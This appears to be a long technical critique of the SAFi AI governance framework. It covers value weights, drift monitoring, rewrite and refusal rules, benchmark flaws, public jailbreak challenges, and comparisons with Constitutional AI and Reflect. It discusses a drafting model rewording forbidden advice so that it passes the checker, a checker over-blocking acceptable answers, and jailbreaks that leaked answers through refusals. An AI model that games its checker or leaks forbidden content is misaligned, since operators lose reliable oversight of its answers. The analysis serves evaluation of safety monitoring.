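SAFi settles this with its weights. Client's best interest counts twice as much as objectivity, so the warning gets the higher total unless it lowers the objectivity score by more than twice as much as it raises the score for client's best interest. This rule is predictable and easy to inspect, but it applies the same two-to-one ratio whether a whole pension or a spare $50 is at stake, unless the Conscience happens to reflect the stakes in its scores.

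Strict priority ranks the values and consults a lower one only when drafts tie on everything above it, so designers don't have to decide how much of one value to trade for another. That makes sense for a few prohibitions, but it works badly with continuous scores, where exact ties are rare. If the client's interests ranked above objectivity, a gain of 0.01 on the first would justify any loss on the second, and the values at the bottom of the list would almost never affect which draft is chosen.

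Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose that a system should recognise such conflicts and handle them by an explicit procedure. They begin by giving each value one or more of three roles: an objective the system tries to improve, a constraint it may not violate, or a norm for how it presents its answer. SAFi's profile already fits this scheme fairly well, since its weighted values are objectives, its hard gates and Will rules are constraints, and its style is a norm of presentation.

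Their system then compares several possible answers. It flags a conflict if it is confident that a meaningful gain on one value requires a meaningful loss on another. SAFi can't do this with a single draft. A low score for objectivity may mean that the Intellect wrote a poor answer, which a rewrite could fix, or that the values conflict, in which case a rewrite only moves the loss to another value.

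After finding a conflict, the system checks whether better measurement would remove it. Suppose the Conscience scores transparency by the number of caveats and client's best interest by how easy the draft is to read. The two scores will often conflict, but a better rubric would fix that. In the pension case, better measurement wouldn't help, because somebody has to decide whether the assistant should volunteer a warning. Hughes and Nguyen call the first kind of conflict "proxy" and the second "normative". If the system can't determine which kind it has found, it treats the conflict as normative and records its uncertainty, which handles low confidence more cautiously than SAFi does.

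For normative conflicts, the system first rules out answers that violate a constraint and tries to reframe the answer at little cost. If that isn't enough, it picks the remaining answer $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{k} c(k)\,E[W_k(s,a)]$$

where $c(k)$ is the credence, or degree of belief, that the system's designers assign to moral theory $k$, and $E[W_k(s,a)]$ is how good that theory expects answer $a$ to be in situation $s$. This is still a weighted sum, but the weights now attach to theories about what matters, and the designers have to state them openly.

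The theories also need a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the outcome. Hughes and Nguyen say that moving the credences in two theories from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse the choice between a blunt answer and a gently framed one. They also suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the available answers. With only two answers, the higher-scoring one under each theory gets a 1 and the other a 0, so the blunt answer wins both times, first by 0.9 to 0.1 and then by 0.7 to 0.3. The choice can change only if the scale allows a larger gap between the answers' scores under the second theory than under the first.

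Their treatment of close calls is more persuasive. If a small change in the weights would change the winner, the system should stop presenting the result as an optimum. It should keep its constraints, require a minimum score on every value, and then either tell the user that the matter is unsettled and offer a few options, or refer it to someone else. The house-price example is probably such a case. Raising the weight of client's best interest from 0.4 to just over 0.5 changes the verdict from pass to rewrite, and it would be hard to argue that only one of those weights is right.

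Finally, when a trade-off is important enough, the system has to tell the user which rule decided it. The Fiduciary might say that it can't suggest a figure because it offers only general education, so the user would at least know to ask someone else. *PRISM* (Diamond, 2025) also avoids a single total. It looks at a question from seven moral perspectives and reconciles them with a method inspired by Pareto optimality, in which one option clearly beats another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. That test can eliminate bad drafts, but it can't choose between the warning and the plain answer in the pension case, since each is better in one respect.

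Hughes and Nguyen's procedure remains a proposal. Their toy benchmark uses five kinds of test to check whether a system follows the procedure. They leave comparing the resulting decisions with independent human moral judgements to future work. Comparing several answers would also make the user wait longer and cost more than checking a single draft, as SAFi does.

### Concerns nobody wrote down

A conflict involves two values on the list, but a draft can also threaten a value that is missing from it. Suppose a user asks the Fiduciary how to persuade his elderly mother to move her savings into an account that he controls. The draft explains joint accounts and powers of attorney, mentions the fees and the tax, and recommends no bank. Because it serves the client and is prudent, transparent and objective, it could get +1 on all four values and a perfect total, even though it may help the user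 take his mother's money.

The score doesn't count the mother's interests because the first value protects only the client. A concern that isn't on the list effectively has a weight of zero. A score of ten out of ten could even mislead an auditor into checking no further. The Intellect might still refuse because of its training, or the Conscience might interpret "prudence" broadly enough to cover the mother, but the operator can't rely on either.

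Broad values leave fewer gaps than narrow ones, but they also leave more to the model's interpretation. The operator could add a fifth value, such as avoiding serious harm to anyone. But the weights have to add up to 1, so the new value takes weight from the others. If it gets 0.2 and the rest shrink in proportion, client's best interest falls to 0.32, and the original price-range draft rises from 0.6 to 0.68 if it gets +1 on the new value. Making the new value a hard gate would protect the mother if the Conscience gave the draft the lowest possible score, but the other values would still lose weight.

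### Who chooses the weights

The preprint doesn't explain why "client's best interest" gets a weight of 0.4. In SAFi, the organisation that runs the assistant makes these decisions. According to the *SAFi* README, editors manage the policies, and only administrators can change organisation-wide settings, including one for policy weighting. Administrators also set the organisation's master charter, according to the May post.

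Machine Sympathizers' *The ∆-Divergence Framework*, from Hughes and Nguyen's group, concedes that the people who design such systems have conflicting values of their own. It proposes publishing the methods and making the reasoning open to audit. That works for researchers who want criticism, but a bank may have less reason to invite it. The bank could give the client's best interest a weight of 0.1 and promotion of its own products 0.5, and a draft that steered the house buyer towards its mortgages would score well. SAFi's auditors could see those weights, but their access is read-only, so they would have to persuade an editor or administrator to change them.

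## What happens after scoring: refusal, rewriting and a running record

When a draft fails the check, SAFi can refuse outright, have the Intellect try again, or send a message that points the user towards something it can help with. Whatever reply the user gets, SAFi adds the scores to a running record that can influence later answers.

### What a failed draft costs the user

The simplest response to a draft that fails the check is to block it. In the preprint's version, the person who asked about a house would get a rejection message and have to work out how to rephrase her question. If the block was a mistake, she would also lose a good answer.

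A rewrite can save the useful part of a draft. The house-price answer only needs its figures removed, and can keep the explanation of how lenders think. The main drawback is delay. In the June design, an answer that passes at once takes two model calls, one to write it and one to score it. A rewrite brings that to four, and the user sees nothing until all four have finished. A rewrite may also change the wording without fixing the problem. An Intellect that has just received a poor mark for personal advice could write that "many buyers on your salary look at homes around $265,000", which is the same advice put less directly.

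SAFi's third response is a refusal that also offers guidance, which Amaya calls a governed redirect. For the house question, the assistant might explain that it can't suggest a price but can describe how lenders assess income. The user then has to ask again, so a redirect is worse for her than a successful rewrite. *The Five Faculties* gives the Conscience a separate method for rating these messages on clarity, helpfulness and tone.

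When a draft breaches a hard gate, the system sends a redirect instead of rewriting the draft. If the bank makes client's best interest a hard gate, the user gets a refusal even though one edit would have fixed the answer. One reason to skip the rewrite is that the Intellect might reword the same advice so that it passes the Conscience's check. But most people who ask the Fiduciary for a number are not attacking it, and a general explanation would serve them well.

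The checks in code may be harsher still. According to the same post, the Will immediately vetoes any draft that fails one. If that rules out a rewrite, a user could lose a whole answer because it lacked a disclaimer that the code could have added.

### Which drafts get out after a second failure

Amaya's accounts differ most on what happens when the rewrite also fails.

| Account | First failure | Second failure |
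|---|---|---|
| Preprint, September 2025 | Rejection message | No second attempt |
| README, January 2026 | One retry | Blocked |
| Post of 31 May 2026 | One rewrite | Redirect |
| *The Five Faculties*, early June 2026 | Redirect for a hard-gate breach, one rewrite for a low score | Best draft released with its low score recorded; redirect only for a critical violation |

The last two accounts are at most eight days apart. In *AI alignment is a systems architecture problem not a prompt problem*, Amaya explains that the Will halts after the second failure to keep the system from rewriting forever. A limit of one rewrite prevents that whether the system then refuses or releases the draft, so this isn't a reason to choose one over the other. In June, Amaya treats a low score as a "soft quality signal" and reserves the redirect for violations he calls critical. He doesn't define "critical", but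 it presumably covers a rewrite that breaches a hard gate.

Suppose the operator has set no hard gates, and the house-price draft scores 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale. The Intellect rewrites it in the less direct form above. The Conscience gives the new draft −0.8 on client's best interest, 1 on prudence and 0 on the other two values, for an overall score of 0.44. The user then gets a redirect according to the May account, but according to the June account she gets the price, and the log records its low score.

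In the June version, the threshold of 0.5 only decides whether the Intellect has to try again. Apart from the checks in code, only a hard gate can keep an answer from the user, and a hard gate fires only at the lowest possible score. If an operator sets a threshold but no hard gates, drafts that score below the threshold can still reach the user, though the operator might reasonably assume they can't.

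The June rule is still sensible for some drafts. A polite "You're welcome" can fall just below 0.5 because one score was slightly negative, and refusing to send it helps nobody. But the rule treats a mediocre draft the same way as one that gives forbidden advice. Dataiku's *Reflection*, a component in which one model critiques another's output, lets the developer choose whether to stop with an error or continue with the last candidate when none meets the judge's expectations. SAFi's June rule improves on the second option by releasing the best draft, since a rewrite can be worse than the original.

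The *SAFi* README predates both posts and describes the older design, so it doesn't resolve their disagreement. The June account is later and more detailed, which is some reason to prefer it, although SAFi's marketing agent wrote it. Operators can test their own copy by setting the threshold close to 1, so that almost every draft fails twice. If ordinary answers still reach the user, the copy works as the June account describes.

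### How the running record works

The Spirit keeps its record as a list of numbers, one for each value. After each answer, it multiplies every score by the weight of its value:

$$p_t = w \odot s_t$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $s_t$ holds the scores for turn $t$, and $\odot$ means that the code multiplies them entry by entry. It then blends the result into a moving average $\mu$:

$$\mu_t = \beta\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)p_t$$

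$\beta$ sets how long past answers continue to influence the average. It defaults to 0.9 in the code Amaya published in February 2026, so each new answer makes up a tenth of the average. After seven more answers, the old average accounts for slightly less than half of the new one. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, which Amaya gives as an example of fast adaptation, the latest answer would make up 90% of the average.

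Finally, the Spirit measures *drift*, or how far the latest answer departs from the earlier average:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{p_t \cdot \mu_{t-1}}{\|p_t\|\,\|\mu_{t-1}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Drift therefore runs from 0 to 2. Amaya reads a drift near 0 as consistent behaviour and a drift near 1 as a sign of significant change.

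Take a Fiduciary that has scored +1 on everything for a long time. Its average equals its weights, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). If the next answer scores −1 on prudence and +1 on the rest, then

$$d = 1 - \frac{0.16 - 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04}{0.28} \approx 0.29$$

If the answer instead scores −1 on client's best interest, as the house-price draft did, the top of the fraction becomes −0.16 + 0.12, and drift is about 1.14. Doubling the weight of the violated value has quadrupled the drift. In general, reversing value $i$ from this starting point gives a drift of $2w_i^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, so drift grows with the square of the weight, whereas the overall score falls in proportion to the weight.

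This makes drift better than the average at catching the house-price draft. The same four scores gave a result of 0.6, which passes, while a drift of 1.14 is well into the range Amaya considers significant. But neither the May nor the June account uses drift to decide whether a draft can go out. An operator could see the warning in the log, but only after the user had received the price.

The drift calculation also leaves out the Conscience's confidence. A −1 given with low confidence has less effect on the overall score but counts in full toward drift. This is arguably safer, though Amaya doesn't present it as a deliberate choice.

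### What drift misses

Cosine depends only on a vector's direction. If every score falls from 1 to 0.5, or even to 0.05, the vector of scores gets shorter but points the same way, so drift is zero. The overall score does fall, so an operator who watches both numbers would notice the decline.

Drift can also raise false alarms. Suppose the assistant replies "You're welcome", and the Conscience scores it 0 on three values and −0.05 on objectivity over a quibble. The arrow is tiny, but it points away from the average, so drift is about 1.38, higher than for the price range. If all four scores are 0, the arrow has no direction, so the cosine is undefined and the February code returns no value for drift.

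A more serious weakness is that drift detects slow change worst, because the average moves along with the behaviour. Suppose the Fiduciary's score on client's best interest falls by 0.05 with each answer, from +1 to −1 over 40 answers, while the other scores stay at +1. With $\beta$ at 0.9, drift never rises above 0.14, less than half of what a single sudden failure on prudence produces. The overall score ends at 0.6, so no draft falls below the threshold. Amaya nevertheless recommends drift for "detecting gradual alignment erosion before it becomes critical".

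A sudden change also stops producing a high drift score if it continues. When the Fiduciary first gives a price range, drift is 1.14. If it keeps giving that kind of answer, drift falls to 0.13 by the eleventh such answer and 0.01 by the twenty-first. If the twenty-second answer follows the rules again, its drift is about 1, because it differs from the rule-breaking answers before it.

An operator could avoid much of this by comparing each answer with a fixed reference as well as the moving average. The weights could serve as that reference, because they are what a perfect answer produces. Measured against them, each of those price ranges would have a drift of 1.14, and drift would rise steadily over the forty-answer decline.

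The 2025 version records only approved answers, so the worst drafts don't affect the advice the Intellect receives. In the later design, a draft that fails the Will's code-based checks never reaches the Conscience. After a rewrite, the Spirit processes both drafts, but Amaya doesn't specify whether both count towards the average.

It is also unclear how many conversations one average covers. The *SAFi* preprint describes a memory of "the conversation", and on 31 May 2026 Amaya wrote of drift across a "user session", but five days earlier Amaya had said that SAFi stores its compliance state across sessions. If each conversation has its own average, that average would show little after five answers, since 59% of it would still come from its starting value. If many users share one average, a price range given to one customer could change the instructions used to answer another.

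### How the note gets back to the Intellect

In the February code, the Spirit writes its coaching note by filling in a template with the overall score, the drift and the weakest value. The note then becomes part of the Intellect's context for the next turn. After the price range, the note might give a coherence of 6.4 out of 10 and a drift of 1.14, and list "client's best interest" as the main area for improvement. The rewrite loop also uses coaching, but the Intellect receives it immediately and applies it to the draft that just failed.

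The note for the next turn is vague because it includes the name of a value but not the problem, which was a price range. The Intellect therefore has to infer its mistake from the conversation. If the next question is about index funds, "improve on client's best interest" could lead it to give more personal advice, which is how many human advisers would understand the phrase. The drift figure also doesn't show whether answers have become better or worse. A good answer after twenty-one bad ones would produce both a perfect score and a warning that something had changed.

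The code may also pick the wrong value as the weakest. Amaya's example of a note gives justice a score of 0.21 and calls it "very low", but he doesn't explain where that number comes from. If it comes from the weighted average, and justice is one of four equally weighted values, the highest possible score is 0.25, so 0.21 is a good result. The problem would be worse for the Fiduciary. After one house-price answer, its average is (0.32, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the lowest scores belong to the three values it did not violate, and the code would write its coaching note about one of those. The problem disappears if the code uses the unweighted scores, which anyone can check in spirit.py.

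### Whether the coaching helps

In the preprint, Amaya calls the loop of scoring and coaching the framework's "key innovation", but makes clear that he has not tested it. His benchmark covers only the Intellect and the Will. He proposes longer studies to test whether coaching improves the Intellect's first drafts and so reduces the number that the Will blocks.

In his February post, Amaya reports that over more than 1,600 interactions the loop "maintained 97.9% long-term consistency" and the Will blocked 20 responses. He doesn't explain how he calculated the consistency figure or compare it with results with the coaching switched off. A model with a fixed profile might be just as consistent without any notes. Consistency is also a weak goal by itself, since an assistant that gave personal advice in every answer would be very consistent.

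Amaya also mentions a philosophical debate in which an opponent exploited an agent's poor reasoning about justice. The drift measure had already picked up the problem, which is some evidence that the detector works. If anything, the episode counts against the coaching, since the weakness was still there during the debate.

SAFi's rewrite loop shares its name with Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues proposed in 2023. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task records a lesson about why it failed, then tries again. On later tasks it looks up the lessons that seem relevant. A tutorial on the method, *Reflexion*, recommends it for agents that face many similar tasks and have an evaluator precise enough to identify which feature of the attempt failed. The tutorial warns that the lessons will be useless if the evaluator is unreliable.

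The Fiduciary probably meets the condition about similar tasks, since customers ask the same kinds of question repeatedly. It meets the condition about the evaluator less well, because a failed program test is definite, while the Conscience's score for prudence is a matter of judgment. The note also contains much less information than a Reflexion lesson. "Do not turn a user's salary into a price range" would be much more useful the next time someone asks about a house than a low score for client's best interest.

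Errors in the scoring could also build up. Suppose the Conscience wrongly treats warnings as a breach of objectivity. It gives a low score to an answer that warns a user against putting her pension into her employer's shares, and the Intellect receives a note to be more objective. The Intellect leaves the warning out of its next answer, which the Conscience scores higher. The record now shows an improvement, although the user has received a worse answer. Nothing inside the loop can reveal this because the Conscience supplies both the coaching and the evidence that it worked.

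A fair test would run the same conversations with and without the notes and have people judge the Intellect's first drafts without knowing which were which. A third version, with a fixed reminder of the values in place of the note, would show whether the moving average adds anything beyond the reminder.

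## What SAFi's own tests show

Amaya has published one controlled comparison between SAFi and a plain model, a benchmark in the 2025 *SAFi* preprint. It covers only the Intellect and the original, model-based Will, so it doesn't test the quality of the Conscience's scores.

Amaya tested two assistants, the Fiduciary and a Health Navigator that offers general health information, with 100 prompts each. *Ideal* prompts are questions that the assistant should answer in full. *Out-of-scope* prompts are off topic, such as a request to the Fiduciary for a recipe. *Trap* prompts are on topic but tempt the assistant to break a rule, for example by asking the Health Navigator for a diagnosis.

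Both systems used gpt-oss-120b to write the answers, and the plain model's system prompt contained the assistant's whole profile, including the values and the Will rules.

| Prompts | SAFi, both assistants | Plain model, Fiduciary | Plain model, Health Navigator | Plain model, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80 of 81 (98.8%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 41 of 41 (100%) | 80 of 81 (98.8%) |
| Out-of-scope | 39 of 39 (100%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 19 (100%) | 38 of 39 (97.4%) |
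| Trap | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) |
| All | 197 of 200 (98.5%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 91 of 100 (91%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |

Almost all of the difference comes from the traps. On the other 120 prompts, SAFi passed 119 and the plain model passed 118. The overall scores therefore depend heavily on Amaya's decision to make 40% of the prompts traps. If only 2% of a bank's questions were traps, the same pass rates would mean about five fewer bad answers per 1,000 questions, which the bank might still think worth paying for.

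Besides the house-price range, the plain model's failures included telling a user whether to pay off student loans or invest, interpreting lab results, and recommending diets to someone with a family history of heart disease. These break the rules, but the abstract on Sciety's page for *SAFi* exaggerates by calling them "catastrophic failures". Another copy of the preprint has "serious failures".

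Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate on traps is about 91% to 99% for SAFi and 62% to 81% for the plain model. Both systems faced the same prompts, and Amaya reports that SAFi's Will caught every case the plain model got wrong, so SAFi's two trap failures must have come on prompts the plain model passed. The systems therefore differed on 24 traps, and SAFi did better on 22 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 28,000 tries. These calculations treat the traps as a random sample of all such questions, but Amaya selected them.

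### What counted as a pass

For each prompt in the benchmark, Amaya set the expected decision in advance as either "approve" or "violation". A system passed if its final decision matched. The data field is named "expected_will_decision", which fits SAFi but not a plain model, which has no Will and makes no approval decisions.

The preprint doesn't specify who or what classified the plain model's answers, and this matters a good deal. If Amaya did it himself, he knew which system he was grading. If Llama did it, SAFi's own checker graded the plain model, and any rule that Llama applies too strictly would have lowered the plain model's score without lowering SAFi's.

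It is also unclear how a good answer to a trap was scored. Suppose the expected decision for the house-price question is "violation", but the Intellect's draft explains how lenders assess income and names no figure. The Will should approve that draft, since it is the kind of answer the rules intend. But SAFi would then fail the test by the preprint's criterion, because "approve" doesn't match "violation".

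This should have happened often. The plain model handled 58 of the 80 traps acceptably, and the Intellect is the same model with similar instructions, so it should have written acceptable drafts for about as many. If every trap had "violation" as its expected decision and the Will judged each draft correctly, SAFi would have passed only about 22 traps. It passed 78, including 56 that the plain model had also passed.

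One explanation is that the Will blocked dozens of acceptable drafts, perhaps because it also reads the user's message and was reacting to the question. If so, the 97.5% is mostly a refusal rate, because the benchmark counted these false blocks as successes and would have given a program that refused everything 100% on the traps.

Amaya may instead have marked many of the traps "approve". But the right decision depends on the draft, and he fixed the expected decisions before the drafts existed, so he would have had to predict which traps would lead the Intellect to write a bad draft. Or the Intellect may have written worse drafts inside SAFi than the same model wrote alone, giving the Will more to catch. Or the scripts may have passed any safe final answer, whatever the formal decision, which would be a better criterion than the one in the preprint.

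The repository contains the raw outputs, so anyone can count how many of the 80 traps ended in "violation" and read the corresponding drafts. Until somebody does, the benchmark is fairly good evidence that SAFi rarely let a forbidden answer through on these traps, but poor evidence of how many good answers it blocked.

The Will blocked the draft for only one of the 81 ideal prompts, which limits how indiscriminate it can have been. Even that block may have been right if, say, the draft had left out the disclaimer. With so few cases, the true block rate on such prompts could be as high as about 7%. But these questions were plainly acceptable, and false blocks are more likely on questions that look like traps but still have a good general answer, such as "I earn $75,000. How do lenders decide what I can borrow?" A useful benchmark would include many of those and have people judge whether the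 final answer followed the rules and whether it helped.

### What else could explain the gap

Amaya attributes the result to separating drafting from checking. But the experiment changed several things at once, and each of the following versions would isolate one of them.

| Version to test | What a score close to SAFi's would suggest |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b judges its own drafts in a second call | SAFi doesn't need a second model |
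| Llama 3.3 70B writes the answers, with no check | Llama follows these rules better than gpt-oss-120b does |
| The Will reads only the user's message | The Will recognises traps and doesn't need to judge drafts |
| The plain model gets the same rules, reworded for a writer | The original prompt put the plain model at a disadvantage |

The version in which the Will reads only the user's message seems the most important, because the benchmark assigns its expected decisions to prompts. A component that could tell a trap from an ordinary question would therefore score well without reading any answers. It would still be a useful filter, but it wouldn't catch bad answers to ordinary questions, which is the main reason to check drafts.

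The wording of the rules is a smaller concern. The Will rules printed in the preprint all begin "Reject any draft that", which is an instruction to a checker, but the plain model, whose job was to write the draft, received them too. This can't have caused much confusion about personal advice, because its worldview also included a direct instruction never to give any. But in the printed excerpts, the disclaimer appears only in a rule for rejecting drafts, and a rule such as "end every answer with this disclaimer" might have worked better.

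Amaya also wrote the rules, assembled the prompts and set the expected decisions. If he adjusted the Will's instructions after seeing it miss certain traps, as most developers would, the final score partly measures how well he fixed cases he already knew about. The preprint doesn't mention keeping back any prompts for the final test. New traps from someone who hadn't worked on SAFi would deal with this problem. The preprint also doesn't report repeated runs, although language models can answer the same prompt differently each time.

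A proper ablation would also need more than 80 traps, which are enough to distinguish SAFi from the plain model but not one decent checker from another. Suppose gpt-oss-120b judged its own drafts and passed 74 traps to Llama's 78. Even if Llama passed the same 74 and four more, two equally good checkers that differed on four traps would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight.

The results also don't carry over to the June 2026 design. In *The Five Faculties*, Amaya supports that design by claiming that "unguarded baselines" fail adversarial prompts at a rate 30 percentage points higher than SAFi. The gap is 30 points only for finance; it is 20 for health and 25 for the two together. The "unguarded" models also had all of SAFi's rules in their prompts. More importantly, the June design relies on the Conscience to stop bad drafts, and the benchmark didn't test the Conscience.

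### A true answer that broke the rules

In one trap, a user gave the Health Navigator a blood pressure reading of 150/95. The plain model called it "stage 2 hypertension" and suggested next steps. The preprint lists this as a failure and says the model "incorrectly diagnosed" the reading.

The answer broke the assistant's rules, which forbid diagnosis, but the stage 2 label was right by current American standards. Under the 2017 guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, stage 2 begins at an upper number of 140 or a lower number of 90. An earlier American classification, from 2003, would have put 150/95 in stage 1, and European guidelines call it grade 1, so the preprint's "incorrectly" may be based on one of those. A doctor would also want readings from at least two occasions before making a diagnosis, so the model made one too soon.

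The *SAFi* README drops the word "incorrectly" and calls the same answer "unqualified medical advice". This describes the problem better, because an operator can have good reasons to forbid even correct diagnoses by an assistant. The assistant can't examine the patient, and the operator may be liable for what the assistant tells her.

The same check can let false statements through. According to the README, the Health Navigator's Will requires a medical disclaimer and rejects diagnoses and treatment advice. A draft containing the disclaimer and the claim that any blood pressure below 160 is normal would satisfy those rules, because it gives no diagnosis or treatment advice. But it could persuade many people with high blood pressure that they are fine. To catch the error, the checker would need medical knowledge and an instruction to use it. The preprint's conclusion that SAFi helps to make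 systems "verifiably safe" therefore goes further than its evidence, which is about compliance with particular rules.

Blocking the true answer can also harm the user. Someone with a blood pressure reading of 150/95 ought to see a doctor, and the plain model at least offered next steps. In the 2025 design, the user gets a rejection message instead. If that message doesn't suggest seeing a doctor, she may be worse off than with the plain model, even though SAFi passes the test.

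### The public attempts to break it

Amaya has also invited people on Reddit and Discord to attack SAFi. By January 2026, the *SAFi* README listed more than 1,435 interactions, 20 interventions by the Will and two confirmed jailbreaks (attacks that got the system to give a forbidden answer). It reports a "defense success rate" of 99.86%.

In both cases, the maths tutor revealed the answer while refusing to give it. One was the 20+32 case. In the other, a user asked for 1+1 in Chinese, and the tutor replied that "instead of telling you 1+1=2" it would ask some guiding questions. Revealing these sums is harmless, but the Fiduciary could make the same mistake and reveal, in its refusal, that a user can afford a $265,000 house.

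The 99.86% figure is a poor measure of the check because it counts every interaction in which nothing went wrong. Some of those may not have been attacks, and in many others the Intellect probably refused without help, as a plain model with the same instructions might have done. Only drafts that break a rule test the Will. If all 20 interventions were correct and nobody missed a leak, there were 22 such drafts and the Will stopped 20 of them, or 91%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 97%. That is still a useful level of protection, and unlike the benchmark, this test involved real people who could adapt their attacks.

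The 91% could be too high or too low. The README describes the interventions as blocked attacks but doesn't explain how anyone checked that each draft broke a rule, so some of the blocks may have been mistakes. Leaks could also have gone unnoticed, although people who beat a public challenge usually want others to know.

A later challenge uses a much weaker model. According to PulseAugur's *Meta's Llama 3.1 8B faces jailbreak challenge*, an AI-generated summary of a post from Amaya's Reddit account, participants get a limited number of prompts to make a science and maths tutor give a direct answer or go off topic. A small model is a sensible choice because it should write more bad drafts for the check to catch. PulseAugur reports no results. To measure what SAFi contributes, Amaya would also need to let people attack the same model without it.

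He deliberately runs SAFi's public demo on a small model for a similar reason. *AI alignment is a systems architecture problem not a prompt problem* also describes two agents that he uses himself, both running on DeepSeek. One helps him manage vendors and deadlines at work, and the other emails him commentary on the day's Bible readings every weekday morning. This suggests that the software is stable enough for daily use, but he doesn't report how often either agent broke its rules or how often SAFi stopped it.

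### What the check costs in time and money

Most operators would be deciding whether to add SAFi to a single model call, but neither the *SAFi* README nor the preprint gives the extra delay or cost of doing so. The README's figures for delay and cost compare well with those of a system that uses large commercial models in every role, but few operators would choose that system.

The README also doesn't explain how Amaya measured the times. It omits the number of runs and the typical answer length, and it lists the cost of the all-commercial system only as "$$$ (High)". The preprint suggests reducing the delay by training a smaller model specifically for the Will, but that wouldn't help the June design, whose Will no longer uses a model.

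Still, the README's total of about half a cent per interaction is cheap. An operator with 100,000 interactions a month would pay about $500, probably much less than one complaint to a regulator would cost. At the same rate, rerunning SAFi on all 200 benchmark prompts would cost about a dollar, though paying people to read the answers would cost more.

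## Self-critique against a constitution by a single model

In SAFi, one model writes and another judges. *Self-critique* is simpler: a model assesses its own draft in writing and usually then revises it. Amaya did not test this, but other researchers have, first to produce training data and later to check live answers.

### Constitutional AI

In 2022, developers usually trained assistants on tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two answers was better. Anthropic had found that this made its assistant evasive, because raters rewarded it for dodging harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human judgements of harm with about ten plain-language principles.

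The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The researchers then use a fixed instruction to have the model identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be a crime. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the hacking.

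This cycle repeats on the revised answer, each time with a principle drawn at random from the constitution. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the original prompts and the final revisions, leaving out the first drafts and the critiques. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a scoring model, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores. (A later paper, *Reflect*, describes the critiques and revisions as material for that scoring model, but they belong to the first stage.)

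Repeated revision made the answers progressively less harmful, and it worked better when the model wrote a critique first. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm.

Drawing one principle at random for each revision is reasonable for producing training data but would make a poor check. Suppose one of ten principles bans personal financial advice, and the house-price draft goes through four revisions. About two times in three, none of those revisions would apply the ban. This hardly matters over thousands of training prompts, because the ban comes up often enough for the model to learn it. But a check on a live answer has to apply every rule to that answer.

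The released model doesn't have to check its answers, so the user gets its first draft. This saves time and money but leaves no verdict for the operator to inspect. New principles also require new training, but not new human judgements of harm.

### Reflect

Bell, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, moved critique and revision to the moment of use. Their method, *Reflect*, requires no training and uses one model for every step:

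1. The model receives the whole constitution with the user's message and writes a draft.
2. In a second call, it receives the constitution, the message and the draft, and scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. Code finds the lowest score. If it is 3 or higher, the user gets the draft.
4. If it is below 3, the model receives the scores as well, writes a critique and then a revised answer, and the user gets the revision.

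With $s_i$ as the score on principle $i$ and $\tau$ as the threshold, the rule for revising is

$$\min_i s_i < \tau, \qquad \tau = 3$$

The critique has to come before the revision because a language model generates each word from the text before it. A critique written afterwards could only justify a revision already written. The scoring step lets good drafts skip revision, which saves computation and avoids unnecessary rewrites that can make an answer worse.

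Reflect does not score the revision. It allows more than one cycle, but Bell and colleagues ran only one in their main experiments. If the model only reworded the house-price range, the user would still get the range. SAFi's June design scores the rewrite but may release it whatever the score. Reflect also has no separate refusal step, so a user gets a refusal only if the model writes one.

Bell and colleagues tested the method with three models on two sets of 500 prompts, both drawn from collections meant to provoke bad answers. GPT-4.1 served as the *LLM judge*, a language model that scores outputs, and rated every answer on every principle from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation, and the *violation rate* is the share of ratings that were violations. The baseline was the model's first draft, written with the whole constitution already in its prompt.

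| Prompts | Model | Violation rate, prompt only | Violation rate, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

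Each answer was judged against 12 principles, so even low rates add up. On the first set, the average GPT-4.1-mini answer broke 0.9 principles before the check and 0.4 after it. The average Claude answer broke 5.7 before and 1.6 after.

Much of this doesn't show in the average ratings. GPT-4.1-mini's average on the first set rose only from 4.55 to 4.65, while its violations fell by more than half. (*Reflect* reports this gain as less than 0.01 in its text but 0.098 in its table of results.) An operator who watched only an average, such as SAFi's overall score, could easily miss such an improvement, or a deterioration.

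Most of the conformity came from including the constitution in the prompt. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.68 on the same 12 principles. Including it raised the average by almost 2.9 points, and the check added another 0.1. Of the three sizes of GPT-4.1 compared, the check helped the smallest most. It raised GPT-4.1-nano's average from 4.10 to 4.61, slightly above GPT-4.1-mini's average with the prompt alone.

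### What the Reflect results measure

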